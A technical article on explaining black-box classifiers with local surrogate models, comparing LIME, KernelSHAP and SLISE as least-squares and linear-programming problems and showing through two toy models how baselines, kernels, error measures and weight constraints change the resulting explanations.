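# Explaining black-box classifiers with linear programs and other convex optimisation: fidelity, interpretability and the role of constraints

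## How a fitted model explains a single prediction

A classifier assigns an input to a class, usually by computing a score, such as the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. It is a black box when people can obtain its outputs for inputs they choose but do not use its internals, either because the owner keeps them secret or because they consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. One family of explanation methods needs only these outputs. The analyst makes many altered copies (perturbations) of the input behind one prediction, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model, called the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's coefficient for each feature, called the feature's weight, serves as the explanation. Fitting a surrogate means solving a small optimisation problem, and different formulations of that problem give different weights.

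The demand for such explanations is partly legal. In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too low. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment that followed, states that the customer may ask for an intelligible account of which personal data went into the decision and how they were used. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient, whereas handing over the algorithm is not. Anyone who can query the model can find out how the result changes with different data. Financial supervisors have similar expectations. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites guidance under which insurers might deploy a complex model only if they also use explanation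 tools and recognise the tools' limits.

### Perturb, query, fit

*LIME Examples*, a set of lecture slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, gives the example of a 22-year-old woman who owns her home, has little in savings and wants to borrow 5,951 for a radio or television. The black box predicts a probability of 0.658 that she is a bad risk. An explanation of this prediction should identify which facts about her account for that number.

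The analyst begins by choosing features that a person can read, which may differ from those the black box uses. A text classifier may run on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) while the explanation uses only the presence or absence of words. For photographs, the usual feature is the superpixel, a patch of adjacent pixels of similar colour. For tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes how the standard software cuts each continuous column into four bins at the quartiles, which gives features such as "income in the same quartile as the applicant's". The choice of features limits what the explanation can express. For example, a list of superpixels cannot show that a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

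The analyst next chooses a set of masks, which are vectors of zeros and ones with one entry per readable feature. A 1 keeps the feature and a 0 replaces it. Seven features allow 128 masks and thirty allow more than a billion, so in most applications the analyst draws a random sample of the masks.

A black box cannot take a mask as input, though. It needs a complete loan application or picture, so something must replace each removed feature, and this replacement is called the baseline. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists the common choices: deleting a word or replacing it with a placeholder, painting a superpixel in an average colour, and filling a table cell with a reference value or a random draw. The choice can change the prediction. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) covered all but one superpixel of a photograph that a neural network had labelled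 "Eskimo dog" with probability 0.83. When they painted each covered superpixel in its own mean colour, the probability was still 0.77, but when they used solid black, the network's top two labels were Siberian husky and chihuahua.

The analyst then queries the black box on every perturbation. The time needed to produce an explanation depends far more on the black box than on the fitting. In 2016, an explanation from 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

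Perturbations closer to the original input also get larger sample weights, because the surrogate should describe the black box near that input. We then fit the surrogate to the masks and outputs and read off its feature weights. A positive weight means that keeping the feature tends to raise the score.

Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* shows the whole sequence on a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a decision tree classifies as spam. Of the five perturbations the chapter prints with words missing, the two that keep "channel!" score 0.99 and the three that drop it score 0.17. A copy missing one of the seven words has a sample weight of 0.86 (six sevenths), and one missing three has 0.57. Of the words the chapter lists for this comment, only "channel!" has a nonzero weight in the fitted model.

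For the credit applicant, the surrogate in the slides uses five features: housing, purpose, amount, sex and duration. It outputs 0.64 for her, close to the black box's 0.658. This surrogate is fitted without masks, on real rows of the training data, each weighted by its similarity to her. A lender or regulator would want to follow up on the inclusion of sex.

### Two toy classifiers

Two classifiers with two features each are small enough to show all their masks at once. The first, Model 1, outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

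| Model 1: first feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model 2 starts at 0.5 and moves up or down.

| Model 2: first feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Let z₁ and z₂ be the two entries of the mask. The formula 0.5 + 0.4z₁ − 0.3z₂ reproduces every row of Model 2, so Model 2 is exactly additive, with weights 0.4 and −0.3. The first feature adds 0.4 whether or not the second is present.

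No such formula exists for Model 1. In an additive formula, each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. In Model 1, the first feature adds 1 when the second is present and nothing when it is missing, so no single weight fits both cases.

Model 1 has counterparts in practice. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained why a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. The surrogate gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination of the two made the rating positive. A reader who concluded from the bar chart that "bad" alone raises the network's rating would be wrong.

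The running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same function as Model 1. When the baseline is both features absent, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, two standard ways of dividing up a prediction, both assign one half to each feature. When the baseline is the first feature present and the second absent, Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both answers are correct, but they compare the prediction with different baselines, so Sarpong and Commey want the baseline stated with every published attribution.

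### What LIME minimises

The best-known version of the procedure is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). By January 2025 Knab and colleagues could count 21,343 papers citing it. For an input x and a black box f, LIME's explanation is the surrogate g, from some class of simple models, that minimises

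L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L is the fidelity loss, a measure of how badly g matches f near x. For linear surrogates it is the weighted squared error

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where the sum runs over the sampled perturbations, z′ is the mask and z is the input built from it. The sample weight comes from a kernel, a function that turns distance into closeness: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance and σ is the width. A large σ gives far-off perturbations nearly as much say as near ones.

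Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's on a stated set of inputs. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define it like accuracy but with the black box's output in place of the truth, so a surrogate that copies a bad classifier perfectly has perfect fidelity. Such a surrogate can be useful because it can reveal what the classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy, but the explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, they found "Posting" in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

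The complexity term, Ω, is a number that stands in for how hard an explanation is to read, such as the depth of a decision tree or the count of non-zero weights in a linear surrogate. It can act as a gradual penalty or a hard limit. For text and images, LIME uses a hard limit, setting Ω to zero for up to K non-zero weights and to infinity beyond that. The count does not measure how well people understand an explanation. Guidotti and colleagues found no work in their survey that had timed people reading one, and Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked patiently through 29,050.

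### Convex problems, linear programs and the two-step fit

Why not simply minimise this objective as it stands? The difficulty lies in the limit K, and some vocabulary from optimisation makes it visible.

The error of each pair of weights (w₁, w₂) can be plotted as a height above a plane. For Model 2, with all four masks counted equally and the best intercept chosen for each pair, the height is (w₁ − 0.4)² + (w₂ + 0.3)². This surface is a round bowl with its lowest point at (0.4, −0.3), and following the slope downhill from any other point leads there.

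A constraint is a condition the weights must meet, such as w₁ ≥ 0. The feasible set contains every choice of weights that satisfies all the constraints. It is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The objective, the function being minimised, is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A problem is convex when both its feasible set and its objective are convex. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, so an algorithm that reduces the objective at each step cannot get stuck at a worse one.

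A linear program is a convex problem with a linear objective and linear equality or inequality constraints. For example, the constraints w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1 define a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a linear program over a bounded region like this has a solution, at least one corner is optimal, so we can minimise −2w₁ − w₂ by comparing its values at the corners. These are 0, −2 and −1, so the minimum is at (1, 0). Minimising squared error is not a linear program because the objective is quadratic, but some other error measures do give linear programs.

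Setting K = 1 in Model 2 restricts the feasible set to the two axes. This set is not convex, because the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves it. The error has two local minima on the set, 0.09 at (0.4, 0) and 0.16 at (0, −0.3), and a downhill search that starts on the second axis can end at the worse one. Checking both is easy with two features, but with 100 features and K = 10 there are about 17 trillion subsets of 10 features to check.

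LIME therefore approximates the answer in two steps, a procedure Ribeiro and colleagues call K-Lasso. The first step selects features with the lasso, which adds a penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the squared error. This problem is convex. At a high λ every weight is zero, and as λ falls, features enter the model one after another until K have been selected. The second step discards the lasso's weights and refits the K selected features by weighted least squares without the penalty.

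Model 2 shows why the refit is needed. The first feature enters when λ drops below 0.8 and the second when it drops below 0.6. Just before the second enters, the lasso has selected the right single feature but given it a weight of 0.1, because the penalty pulls every weight towards zero. The refit restores 0.4. (On correlated features the lasso's selection need not be the best K, and nothing in the second step repairs that.)

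The LIME package differs from the paper here. According to its documentation, the default for K up to 6 is forward selection, which adds features one at a time. For larger K, the package fits all the features and keeps those with the largest contributions. The final fit is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Two explanations called LIME may therefore come from different optimisation problems.

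### Fidelity depends on the samples

The credit slides report a loss of 4.82 for their surrogate, but a reader cannot tell whether that is good without knowing the number of rows and the spread of the outputs. R squared (R²) accounts for both. It is 1 minus the surrogate's weighted squared error divided by the weighted squared error of the best constant. A value of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box perfectly on the samples, and 0 means it fits no better than the constant. The LIME package returns this score with each explanation.

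Both numbers measure how well the fitted model matches the classifier on the perturbations the analyst drew, using the sample weights the analyst chose. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) writes LIME's loss as an expectation over a distribution of masks, so the loss depends on the distribution used.

In Model 1, the feature weights and R² depend on how the samples are weighted. Suppose each removed feature multiplies the sample weight by q, as LIME's kernel does when the squared distance is the number of features removed. Weighted least squares over the four masks gives both features a weight of 1/(1 + q) and an R² of 2/(2 + q).

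| Factor q | Kernel width σ | Weight of each feature | Surrogate's output with neither feature | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no kernel | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.67 | −0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.91 | −0.83 | 0.95 |

The black box is the same in every row, but as the kernel narrows, R² rises and the surrogate's output for the input with neither feature moves further from the true value, 0. If the analyst never samples that input, the surrogate fits the other three with weights of 1 and 1 and an R² of 1. For Model 2, the weights are 0.4 and −0.3 and R² is 1 every time, because an additive surrogate can match an additive black box on every input.

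Settings used in practice vary at least as widely as the rows of that table. For tabular data, the LIME package draws 5,000 samples by default and sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 3 for a table with 16 columns. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 samples and a width of 0.1. Molnar could not find where the 0.75 comes from, and his chapter gives a one-feature example in which changing the width reverses the explanation. For text, the default width is 0.25, which *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) judges unsatisfactory in many respects, since other widths can lead to different weights.

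For tabular data, the package also centres its samples on the average of the training data unless the user asks for samples around the case being explained. If an applicant is unusual, most of the samples used for her "local" explanation may therefore describe people quite unlike her. The R² of such a fit is hard to interpret without knowing the number of samples, the kernel width and where the samples were centred.

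## Choosing the error to minimise: least squares and linear programs

LIME minimises squared errors, but an analyst can minimise the sum of the absolute errors or the largest error, and either choice turns the fit into a linear program. The choice of error determines whether the explanation of Model 1 includes both features, one or neither. It makes no difference for Model 2, because the additive formula fits that model exactly.

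All the fits use n samples and d features. Sample i has a mask with one entry zᵢⱼ for each feature j, a black-box output yᵢ and a sample weight πᵢ. The surrogate has an intercept b and weights wⱼ. Its residual on sample i is the black-box output minus the surrogate's prediction, rᵢ = yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ.

### Least squares

Weighted least squares minimises Σ πᵢrᵢ². At the lowest point the slope is zero in every direction, so differentiating with respect to b and then each wⱼ gives the normal equations:

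Σ πᵢrᵢ = 0, and Σ πᵢrᵢzᵢⱼ = 0 for every feature j.

The weighted residuals must sum to zero over all the samples and, for each feature j, over the samples that keep it. This gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have exactly one solution unless the samples cannot separate the features, for example because two words are always removed together.

For Model 1, with each mask sampled once and equal sample weights, the equations are

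4b + 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 1
2b + 2w₁ + w₂ = 1
2b + w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives w₁ = w₂, and solving the remaining equations gives b = −1/4 and both weights equal to 1/2. This is the no-kernel fit from the earlier table, which has an R² of 2/3. The residuals are 1/4 when both features are present or both absent, and −1/4 when only one is present.

This surrogate outputs −0.25 for the input with neither feature, which cannot be a probability. Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023), in *LIPEx*, object to fitting probabilities with an unbounded linear function for this reason. Their surrogate passes its linear scores through a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. They fit all the classes at once by minimising the squared Hellinger distance, ½Σ(√p − √q)², where p and q are the black box's and the surrogate's probabilities for each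 class. On text, they report that this ran about 53% faster than LIME repeated for every class. The drawback is that the problem stops being convex: the distance never exceeds 1, and a convex function of the weights that stays below a ceiling everywhere must be constant. A simpler remedy is to fit a linear surrogate to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. (It would fail on Model 1, whose outputs of exactly 0 and 1 have infinite log odds.)

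### Two linear programs

The absolute value has a kink at zero, so Σ πᵢ|rᵢ| is not a linear function. The standard trick is to add one unknown per sample, tᵢ, as a cap on the size of its residual:

minimise Σ πᵢtᵢ subject to −tᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every sample i.

The objective and constraints are linear in b, the wⱼ and the tᵢ. Minimising lowers each cap tᵢ as far as the constraints allow, so tᵢ = |rᵢ| at the optimum. A lasso-style penalty λΣ|wⱼ| can be handled the same way, with a cap sⱼ on each |wⱼ| and λΣsⱼ added to the objective. Requirements on the sign or order of the weights are also linear, so they can be added directly. *Robust Linear Regression for Machine Learning* (Welke, 2021) shows how to solve the basic version in Python.

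For the smallest worst-case error, all the samples share one cap:

minimise t subject to −t ≤ rᵢ ≤ t for every sample i.

| Fit | Unknowns | Inequalities | With 10 features and 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | d + 1 | none | 11 unknowns |
| Least absolute error | n + d + 1 | 2n | 5,011 unknowns, 10,000 inequalities |
| The same with a penalty | n + 2d + 1 | 2n + 2d | 5,021 unknowns, 10,020 inequalities |
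| Smallest worst-case error | d + 2 | 2n | 12 unknowns, 10,000 inequalities |

These are small problems for modern solvers.

For Model 1, one identity is enough to solve both programs by hand. Let r₀₀, r₁₀, r₀₁ and r₁₁ be the residuals at the four masks. The intercept and both weights cancel in r₀₀ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₁₁, so it equals the same combination of the outputs, 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The four absolute errors of any surrogate therefore add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/4.

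The least-squares fit has four errors of 1/4 and reaches both limits. It is the only fit with a worst-case error of 1/4, because that requires all four residuals to have size 1/4 and specific signs, which determines b and the weights. The worst-case program therefore returns the least-squares fit. That fit is also optimal for the absolute-error program, but so are many others.

### Checking an optimum with the dual

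The identity is a small case of linear programming duality. Every linear program has a companion program, the dual, whose feasible points give limits on how good the original's solution can be. For least absolute error, the dual has one unknown uᵢ per sample:

maximise Σ uᵢyᵢ subject to Σ uᵢ = 0, Σ uᵢzᵢⱼ = 0 for every feature j, and −πᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ πᵢ.

This gives a limit because, for any feasible u and any surrogate, the equalities cancel the intercept and the weights, so Σ uᵢyᵢ = Σ uᵢrᵢ. Since |uᵢ| ≤ πᵢ for every i, Σ uᵢrᵢ ≤ Σ πᵢ|rᵢ|. Every feasible u therefore gives a lower bound on every surrogate's error, and by linear programming duality the highest such bound equals the smallest error.

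Anyone given a surrogate and a list of uᵢ can therefore check the surrogate without a solver. If the uᵢ satisfy the constraints and the two sums agree, no other surrogate has a smaller absolute error on those samples. For Model 1, with the masks in the order neither, first only, second only, both, the list is (1, −1, −1, 1) and both sums are 1. The certificate covers only the samples in the sum, not masks that the analyst never queried.

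The dual values also show how each sample affects the fit. Where the surrogate's output is too low, uᵢ equals πᵢ, and where it is too high, uᵢ equals −πᵢ. A value strictly between the two can occur only at a sample that the surrogate matches exactly. The optimum is unique if enough samples have in-between values to determine b and the weights, but Model 1 has no such samples.

The other two programs have similar duals. With the penalty, the condition for each feature loosens to |Σ uᵢzᵢⱼ| ≤ λ. For the worst-case error (with equal sample weights), the equalities stay and the single condition Σ|uᵢ| ≤ 1 replaces the separate limits on each uᵢ. The list above, with each value divided by 4, then certifies the worst-case error of 1/4.

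### Four explanations of one prediction

At a corner of the absolute-error program, the surrogate matches at least d + 1 samples exactly. For Model 1, that means three of the four masks. There are four such fits, one for each mask left out, and each has a total error of 1.

| Intercept; weights | Mask it gets wrong | Surrogate's output there | True output | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
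| 0; 0, 0 | both features | 0 | 1 | neither feature matters |
| 0; 1, 0 | first only | 1 | 0 | only the first matters |
| 0; 0, 1 | second only | 1 | 0 | only the second matters |
| −1; 1, 1 | neither feature | −1 | 0 | both matter |

These four points are the corners of a tetrahedron, and every point inside it is also optimal. The least-squares fit is its centre. A simplex solver moves from corner to corner and stops at one of the four, and which one may depend on the order of the columns. An interior-point solver approaches the optimum through the middle of the feasible set, so it will usually end near the centre unless it has a final step that moves to a corner. Two people could therefore solve the same linear program on the same data and get different explanations, both correctly certified as optimal.

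A small penalty on the weights breaks the tie, but for any λ above zero the only optimum is (0; 0, 0), which has the same error as the other tied solutions and no penalty. The explanation then uses neither feature, although the classifier's output depends on both. The lasso does better here because it shrinks both weights steadily from 1/2 as λ grows, and they reach zero only at λ = 1.

Unequal sample weights also break the tie, because the program leaves out the mask with the smallest sample weight. If we lower the sample weight of the "second only" mask from 1 to 0.99, the unique optimum is (0; 0, 1). If we lower that of the "first only" mask instead, it is (0; 1, 0). The first change moves the least-squares weights from 0.500 and 0.500 to about 0.499 and 0.501.

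Drawing more samples doesn't fix this. If the analyst draws 5,000 masks at random, each of the four possible masks appears about 1,250 times, and the program leaves out whichever appears least often. Each of the four explanations therefore appears in about a quarter of the runs, as it would with five million samples. With 5,000 samples, the least-squares weights typically stay within about 0.02 of one half.

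Model 1 is not especially unusual. With equal sample weights, the same four-way tie appears for any two-feature black box whose outputs are not exactly additive. LIME's kernel prevents the tie because, at any finite width, it gives the smallest sample weight to the input with neither feature. Least absolute error then always gives (−1; 1, 1) for Model 1, whereas the least-squares weights vary with the kernel width.

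An analyst who uses one of these programs can find out how much freedom is left. After solving it, she fixes the total error at its minimum and then minimises and maximises each weight in turn, which takes 2d further linear programs. On Model 1 each weight turns out to range from 0 to 1, and publishing that range would be more honest than publishing one corner. (The least core, another linear program, also raises the question of which optimum to report.)

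Least squares avoids exact ties, but very different surrogates can still fit almost equally well. *SLISEMAP* (2022), which presents a method for mapping items so that those sharing a local surrogate lie close together, notes that a data point may have several explanations of roughly equal fidelity. For a network that separates handwritten 2s from 3s, roughly four linear models were enough to explain every image reasonably well. The least-squares answer for Model 1 is unique, but it gets all four outputs wrong. Its uniqueness comes from squaring the errors and is not evidence that the black box splits the credit evenly.

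### When one sample is far off

The usual argument for absolute errors is that they resist outliers, samples far from the pattern of the rest. Outliers can easily arise with tabular data, where a random draw may replace each removed value, so the same mask can produce different outputs.

Suppose we query Model 2 three times on each mask. In one of the three samples that keep only the first feature, the random replacement creates a bizarre applicant, and the output is 0 instead of 0.9. This changes the least-squares weights from 0.4 and −0.3 to 0.25 and −0.15, but least absolute error still gives exactly the original weights. The bad sample's uᵢ is already at its limit, so moving its output further from the pattern would not change the fit.

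The worst-case program does badly here. Its fit has to pass midway between 0.9 and 0 on that mask, which sets the error cap at 0.45 for every sample. That cap is so loose for the other samples that any first weight from −0.5 to 0.4 is optimal, so one sample out of twelve has left even the sign of the weight undetermined. When the outputs are reliable, though, the worst-case fit, unlike the others, guarantees that the surrogate is off by at most t on every sampled mask.

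Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown value, the smallest fraction of bad samples that can push a fit arbitrarily far off. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust regression via error tolerance* that this value is 1/n for least squares on n samples, so one bad sample is enough, and that no method can be expected to exceed 0.5. They add that minimising absolute errors is often more robust in practice but just as vulnerable in theory as minimising squared errors.

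The theoretical weakness comes from leverage points, samples with extreme inputs. If one applicant's recorded income is a thousand times everyone else's, a small change in the surrogate's slope produces a huge error on that sample, so the fit shifts towards it. In experiments with synthetic data, Björklund and colleagues replaced the inputs of some samples with values around 10. The lasso broke down at once, and a smoothed form of quantile regression, the family to which least absolute error belongs, did so soon after.

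Masks contain only zeros and ones, so no entry can be extreme. The weakness therefore matters mainly for surrogates fitted to raw columns such as income. It can also matter for masks if only one sample removes a feature, because that sample's output alone then determines the feature's weight.

A more basic objection to robust fitting is that, for a deterministic black box with a fixed baseline, an outlying sample is part of the classifier's behaviour, not a recording error. The solution (0; 0, 0) for Model 1 is optimal because it treats the input with both features as an outlier, but the prediction for that input is the one it should explain.

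One fix is to require the surrogate to match the black box exactly at the explained input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) imposes this condition on sparse linear surrogates and measures the remaining error by ¼(y − y′)², where y and y′ are the outputs of the black box and the surrogate. When both outputs are labels of −1 or +1, this error is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. In Model 1 the condition is b + w₁ + w₂ = 1, which removes the empty explanation but leaves the other three corners tied.

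### SLISE

SLISE (sparse linear subset explanations) combines an exact fit at the explained input with a much stronger form of robustness. It looks for the largest set of data items that one linear surrogate can match to within a tolerance ε, and ignores the rest. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2019), in *Sparse Robust Regression for Explaining Classifiers*, introduced it with the loss

Σ (rᵢ²/n − ε²) + λΣ|wⱼ|,

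where the first sum runs only over the items with |rᵢ| ≤ ε. Each item inside the tolerance lowers the loss by nearly ε² or more precisely by ε² minus its own small share, while all the squared residuals together, once divided by n, add at most ε². Getting one more item inside therefore always counts for at least as much as reducing the errors of those already there. To force the surrogate through the explained item, the method subtracts that item's features and output from everyone else's. For classifiers it fits log odds.

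SLISE also doesn't perturb the data. It queries the black box only on real data, so it avoids impossible inputs, such as a particle collision that violates conservation of energy.

The problem is not convex, because an item outside the tolerance contributes nothing, however far it misses. Björklund and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and that it is hard even to approximate. Their algorithm starts from a smooth version equivalent to the lasso, which is convex. It then sharpens the tolerance in steps, starting each step from the previous solution. The method guarantees only a local optimum. In an example from the 2022 paper, three of the four rules for choosing a starting point got stuck near a cluster of outliers, and only the rule that tries many random starts (500 by default) avoided this.

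In return, the exact problem has a breakdown value of 0.5, the best possible. In the 2019 tests, the algorithm handled 10,000 items with 1,000 features in under 100 seconds, while the other robust methods reached the ten-minute limit.

The 2019 paper has a toy example that shows what using only real data does to an explanation. A classifier estimates the probability that a person has a high income:

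| | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Old | 0.22 | 0.61 |

For an old, highly educated professor, LIME ranks education as the most important feature. SLISE ranks age first, because the data come from a university department where hardly anyone has low education. The classifier is a logistic regression with a coefficient of 1.73 for education and 1.26 for age, so LIME describes it correctly, although Björklund and colleagues call LIME's answer misleading. SLISE describes which feature separates the people in this dataset. A customer who wants to know how different feature values would have changed her result needs an answer like LIME's, even if few people in the dataset have those values.

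*Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) uses five datasets to compare SLISE with LIME and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. SLISE and SHAP match the explained prediction exactly by construction, but LIME does not. On a dataset of cars, LIME's average error at the explained prediction was 0.23, worse than the 0.19 of a single linear model fitted to all the cars.

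The paper also measures coverage, the share of data items on which the surrogate comes within 0.1 of the black box. On a table of particle jets, coverage was 0.74 for SLISE, 0.29 for LIME and 0.27 for SHAP. This measure favours SLISE, because SLISE optimises almost the same quantity, and the single linear model for all the jets also scored 0.74. SLISE did beat the single model on handwritten digits, by 0.70 to 0.38. When the researchers altered the features that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved, SLISE did about as well as the others.

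### The Shapley value as a regression

SHAP's exact match comes from a constraint in a least-squares problem. The Shapley value was invented to divide a payoff among players, which here are the features. Starting from the baseline, we add the features one at a time in some order and record how much each one changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all orders. In Model 1, a feature changes nothing if it is added first and adds 1 if it is added second, so each feature gets 1/2. In Model 2, the order makes no difference and the values are 0.4 and −0.3.

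Averaging over orders does not look like fitting a surrogate, but it gives the same numbers as a particular weighted regression. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits the result to Charnes and colleagues in 1988. Sarpong and Commey cite the proof by Lundberg and Lee, who brought it into machine learning in 2017 under the name KernelSHAP. For a mask that keeps s of the d features, the sample weight is

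π(s) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of masks that keep exactly s features. At s = 0 and s = d the formula divides by zero. An infinite sample weight tolerates no error, so the surrogate must match the black box exactly on the empty mask and the full one. The intercept is then the baseline output, and the weights add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

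For Model 1, these conditions are b = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1. The other two masks each have a sample weight of 1/2, so the regression minimises ½w₁² + ½w₂², which gives w₁ = w₂ = 1/2.

The general proof starts by setting the derivatives to zero under the constraint, which gives one equation per feature. Subtracting the equation for feature i from the one for feature j leaves (wⱼ − wᵢ) on one side, multiplied by the total sample weight of the masks that keep j and drop i. Among masks with s features, that total is 1/d for every s from 1 to d − 1, because the kernel cancels the number of such masks. The difference wⱼ − wᵢ is therefore a weighted sum, over every group T of the other features, of the output with T and j minus the output with T and i. The coefficient is |T|!(d − |T| − 2)!/(d − 1)!, which is also what averaging over orders gives for the difference between two Shapley values. The weights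 and the Shapley values have the same pairwise differences and the same total, so they are equal.

This kernel is not based on closeness to the original input. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature has the same sample weight (0.1) as a mask that keeps nine, and about 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. LIME's kernel would give the one-feature mask far less weight than the nine-feature mask. Both methods run a weighted regression on masks, and much of their disagreement comes from these sample weights and the two exact matches.

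The result depends on squaring the errors. If we keep both constraints on Model 1 but minimise the absolute error, the objective is ½|w₁| + ½|w₂|, and all pairs of non-negative weights that sum to 1 are equally good.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that computing Shapley values exactly for d features takes at least 2^d operations. With 20 features, that is over a million. KernelSHAP therefore fits the regression to a sample of masks, which gives an estimate of the values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) treats the regression on all the masks as a working approximation of the black box, and the sampled regression as an estimate of that approximation. Adding terms to the regression allows a closer approximation.

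PolySHAP, described in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, does this by adding products of features. On Model 1 the surrogate could then be z₁z₂, which is the black box itself, so its fidelity would be perfect. Its Shapley values would still be 1/2 and 1/2, and a reader who sees only those two numbers could not tell Model 1 from a classifier that adds one half for each feature.

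## Constraints on the weights: sign, order, sparsity and smoothness

SHAP forces the surrogate to match two of the black box's outputs. An analyst can also put conditions on the weights, for instance that none may be negative or that one feature must have a larger weight than another. Such conditions usually come from knowledge of the subject. They can make an explanation more stable but also wrong, because a surrogate whose weights cannot be negative cannot show that a feature lowers the score.

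Model 2 is useful for measuring how much constraints reduce fidelity, because its unconstrained weights of 0.4 and −0.3 are exactly right. With equal sample weights, the squared error is again (w₁ − 0.4)² + (w₂ + 0.3)², so a constrained fit is the permitted point nearest to (0.4, −0.3). The best constant prediction has an error of 0.25, so R² = 1 − error/0.25.

### Non-negative weights

The constraint is wⱼ ≥ 0 for every feature j. Being linear, it keeps least squares convex and the linear programs linear. *Algorithms for Fitting the Constrained Lasso* (2016) treats the lasso with this condition, the "positive lasso", as one case of a lasso with linear inequalities. The usual reasons for it are that the analyst knows which way a feature ought to push, and that a list of contributions is easier to read when nothing in it cancels. (The least core can carry the same condition on its payoffs.)

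For Model 2, the nearest permitted point is (0.4, 0), with an intercept of 0.35. The error is 0.09 and R² falls from 1 to 0.64. The second feature lowers every black-box score by 0.3, but the surrogate gives it a weight of zero, the same as a feature the black box ignores. For the input with both features, the surrogate gives 0.75 and the black box gives 0.6. Nobody would notice the problem from R² alone, since even the best additive surrogate for Model 1 has an R² of only 0.67.

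Non-negativity harms other fits more. In the Shapley regression, where the weights must add up to 0.1, it gives weights of 0.1 and 0, so the helpful feature also loses three quarters of its weight. With absolute errors, the second weight is again 0 and any first weight from 0.1 to 0.7 is optimal, although Model 2 had a unique answer under every error measure before we added the constraint.

### The price of a binding constraint

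A constraint binds when the optimum sits on its boundary and would move if we removed it. Each constraint has a multiplier, which measures how fast the error would fall if we loosened it slightly. Suppose we require w₂ ≥ c instead of w₂ ≥ 0. As long as the constraint binds, the smallest error is (c + 0.3)². The multiplier is the slope of this error at c = 0, which is 0.6 units of squared error per unit of the bound. The constraint w₁ ≥ 0 has a multiplier of 0, because the first weight is positive anyway.

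Loosening the bound to −0.01 lowers the error from 0.09 to 0.0841, close to the predicted fall of 0.006. The rate does not hold for large changes because it shrinks as the weight approaches its true value of −0.3. Removing the bound has the same effect as loosening it by 0.3, for which a constant rate of 0.6 per unit would predict a fall of 0.18, twice the original error. In the absolute-error program, the rate stays at 2 per unit all the way to −0.3.

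Solvers generally return multipliers along with the weights, so reporting them takes no extra computation. They show why a weight is 0, which a bar chart of the weights does not. When a feature's weight is 0, a multiplier of 0 means that the surrogate does not need the feature, while a multiplier of 0.6 means that the constraint has suppressed it.

### When the analyst knows the sign

A sign constraint is justified when the black box is monotone in the feature, so that raising the feature never lowers the output if everything else stays fixed. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, gives the example of a model that predicts default from the number of past-due payments, among other features. The sign also depends on the baseline. If the mask replaces three past-due payments with none, keeping the feature can only raise the predicted risk, but if the mask replaces them with five,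 keeping the feature can only lower it.

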